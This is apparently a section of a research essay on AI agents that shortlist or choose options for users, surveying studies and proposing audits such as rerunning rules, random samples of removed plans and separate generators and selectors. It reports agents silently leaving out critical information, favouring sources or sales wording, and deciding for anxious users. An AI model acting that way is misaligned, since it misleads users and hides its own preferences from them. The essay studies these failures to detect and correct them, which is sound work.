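Agents choose differently from the people they act for, even without a planted preference. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose, for each of 1,000 users, between pairs of Facebook pages the user already followed. Its choices were slightly more popular than random picks from the same pairs and covered a slightly narrower range of topics. An agent that knew about the user kept the user's choices more distinctive than a generic agent did, but narrowed the range of topics more.

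In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150, and agents chose for them from the same catalogues. The generic agent's choices were far more mainstream than people's own, though more varied. The personalized agent's choices were more unusual than people's own but drew on a narrower range of psychological profiles. Most personalized agents also failed to make more unusual choices for people whose own choices were more unusual. An agent could therefore leave out the favourite option of someone with rare tastes, even if its choices are varied on average.

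### Telling an AI's preferences from the user's

Kops and Tsakas (2026) show in *Choice via AI* why a user has only weak evidence for trusting an agent when its recommendations keep matching what she would have picked. In their model, an AI receives a menu of options but may misread it, overlooking some options or considering ones that aren't there. It then recommends the option it ranks highest among those it considered. An observer sees the menu and the recommendation, but not the AI's ranking or whether it misread the menu.

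The basic assumption is *monotonicity*, which means that if the AI considers a plan on one menu, it also considers that plan on any larger menu that contains the first. Suppose the AI recommends D from a menu of D and H, and B from all eight plans. It must have considered D on the short menu, so it also considered D on the long one. Since it recommended B there, it ranks B above D.

A plan that the AI never recommends gives no such evidence. Suppose a user prefers B to E and E to F. The AI recommends B whenever B is on the menu and otherwise E, even from a menu that contains only F. On every menu with at least two of these plans, it recommends the plan she would choose. But it might rank F first, which she can't see because it always overlooks F. In that case, if its developers fix the misreading, it will start to recommend F, and she will discover that their rankings differed all along.

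Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can recover the AI's whole ranking under *double monotonicity*, which adds the requirement that if everything the AI considers on one menu is among what it considers on another, the first menu is contained in the second. The ranking can then be compared with the user's. The AI could still confuse plans consistently, treating B as C and C as B. *Idempotence* rules this out by requiring that applying the AI's interpretation to its own result changes nothing. With both conditions, the AI reads every menu correctly, and its choices pass a standard test of rationality, which is that if it picks B when C is available, it never picks C when B is available.

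The experiments suggest that real agents fail earlier than this. An agent that looks carefully at three results may overlook the same three among a hundred, which would break even basic monotonicity. Wang's models also chose differently when the same two listings swapped places, although the order of a menu doesn't matter in the theory. An observer may be unable to say that such an agent has one ranking. Testers would have to repeat each menu in several orders and lengths before concluding whose preferences the agent follows.

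### Three reasons an option is missing

When a person's favourite plan is missing from the shortlist, she can't tell which of three causes is responsible, and each needs a different fix. The generator may never have written the plan. An unbiased rule may have removed it, as the worst-case rule removes D. Or a biased selector may have removed it because of its source, its wording or its position among the candidates.

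Someone who has saved the pool can tell them apart:

1. Search the pool for the plan. If it isn't there, the cause is generation.
2. If it is there, run the stated rule again on the recorded scores. If the rule removes the plan again, the selector did what it claimed, and the question is whether the rule suits this person.
3. If the selector is a language model without an exact rule, run it again with the sources hidden, the praise deleted and the order shuffled. If the plan now survives much more often than in repeated runs with nothing changed, the removal was biased.

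Bias can also get into the scores. If a model gave a plan low scores because of its source, even an unbiased rule will remove it in step 2, and the removal will look legitimate. The scores therefore need the same blind check as the selection.

### Five remedies and what tests show

The five remedies below catch different causes. Apart from the last, none of them helps much when the plan was never generated.

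| Remedy | Never generated | Removed by an honest rule | Removed by a biased selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the selection rule | no | yes, if someone reruns it | yes, unless the bias is in the scores |
| Report how many plans were removed, with a summary | no | often | only if the summary is independent |
| Show a random sample of removed plans | no | at a measurable rate | at a measurable rate |
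| Let people open the full pool | only by its absence | yes, if they look | yes, if they look |
| Use separate systems to generate and prune | if another generator writes it | no | if the selectors' biases differ |

#### A published rule

Publishing a rule works best when the rule is a formula, as it is for regret-minimizing sets. Publishing a language model's instructions reveals much less, because they wouldn't mention a preference for Booking.com. As a partial substitute, Wang tested showing each tool's limits as separate fields and removing the sales text. This raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on numeric limits from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from weakening the effect of praise, since the model was right 84% of the time with ordinary prose that contained no praise. Song and colleagues found that agents showed less source preference when the source was hidden, when missing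 information was supplied, or when they were told not to rely on preconceptions about sources.

Disclosure had mixed results. In Wang's exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label cut the advantage of sales text by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. A general warning that some tools came from commercial partners affected only one model.

#### A count and a summary

If the list showed A, C and F, a program could report that it removed five plans, three of which have a speed of at least 7 and save more than F. The person who needs that speed would know at once that the list left out better plans for her.

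In the closest test, Cahyono gave the models a one-line instruction not to drop critical information and to say so if they left details out. The share of answers that left out something critical without saying so fell to between 2% and 8%, but much of the content was still missing. For Gemini, that share fell from 54% to 5%, while the share missing something critical, disclosed or not, fell only from 68% to 58%. A notice therefore helps little unless the reader can act on it. The selector also should not write the summary alone, because a model that underrates a source is likely to describe that source's items as poor.

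#### A random sample of removed plans

Showing readers a random sample of the removed plans works much better for auditing the selector than for recovering one reader's favourite. If a program removes 195 of 200 plans, including her favourite, and shows her five of the 195 at random, the chance that her favourite is among them is 2.6%. For an audit, suppose 1,000 readers each see one randomly chosen removed plan next to the one they picked, and 30 say they would switch. On average, then, about 3% of the removed plans, or six per reader, were better than the reader's choice. Each reader has to read only one extra plan.

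Every removed plan has some chance of being seen, so the responses can also help correct the selector. The sample has to come from a simple random draw that the selector cannot influence. Wang, Cahyono and Song and colleagues did not test such samples, so their results don't show how well people would judge a plan presented this way.

#### Access to the full pool

Matz and colleagues provide some evidence for leaving the whole pool open. In their second study, people could see all 150 items, sorted either randomly, by generic ChatGPT or by a personalized version. The sorting method made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. AI sorting seems much less risky than AI selection when every item stays available, though Matz and colleagues didn't check whether people found their favourites. Participants also had to pick at least ten items, which gave them a reason to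 browse. Someone who wants one plan has less reason to browse, and open access, like lenient narrowing, protects only people who look through the options.

#### Separate systems

Google's AI co-scientist separates generating from pruning. Separating them helped in Cahyono's small version, which used a single model for both steps. The model first listed the points the user had to know, without seeing her profile, and then wrote the short answer. This restored more of the missing content than the one-line instruction did in four of the five models. When the user was anxious and wanted short answers, it also cut the share of answers in which DeepSeek decided for her from 60% to 15%.

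Using several selectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three critics wrongly removes a person's favourite 20% of the time, and the program keeps any plan that at least one of them keeps. She loses her favourite 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Drexler allows one model to fill every role, which would bring the system close to the second case. Choosing models from different companies may not be enough, since their outputs and preferences are similar. For ten of the 12 most common sources that Song and colleagues examined, no model favoured the source while another avoided it. The models did differ on order. The OpenAI models favoured the first listing and Claude the second, so combining them could cancel some of that bias, though shuffling the list does the same with one model.
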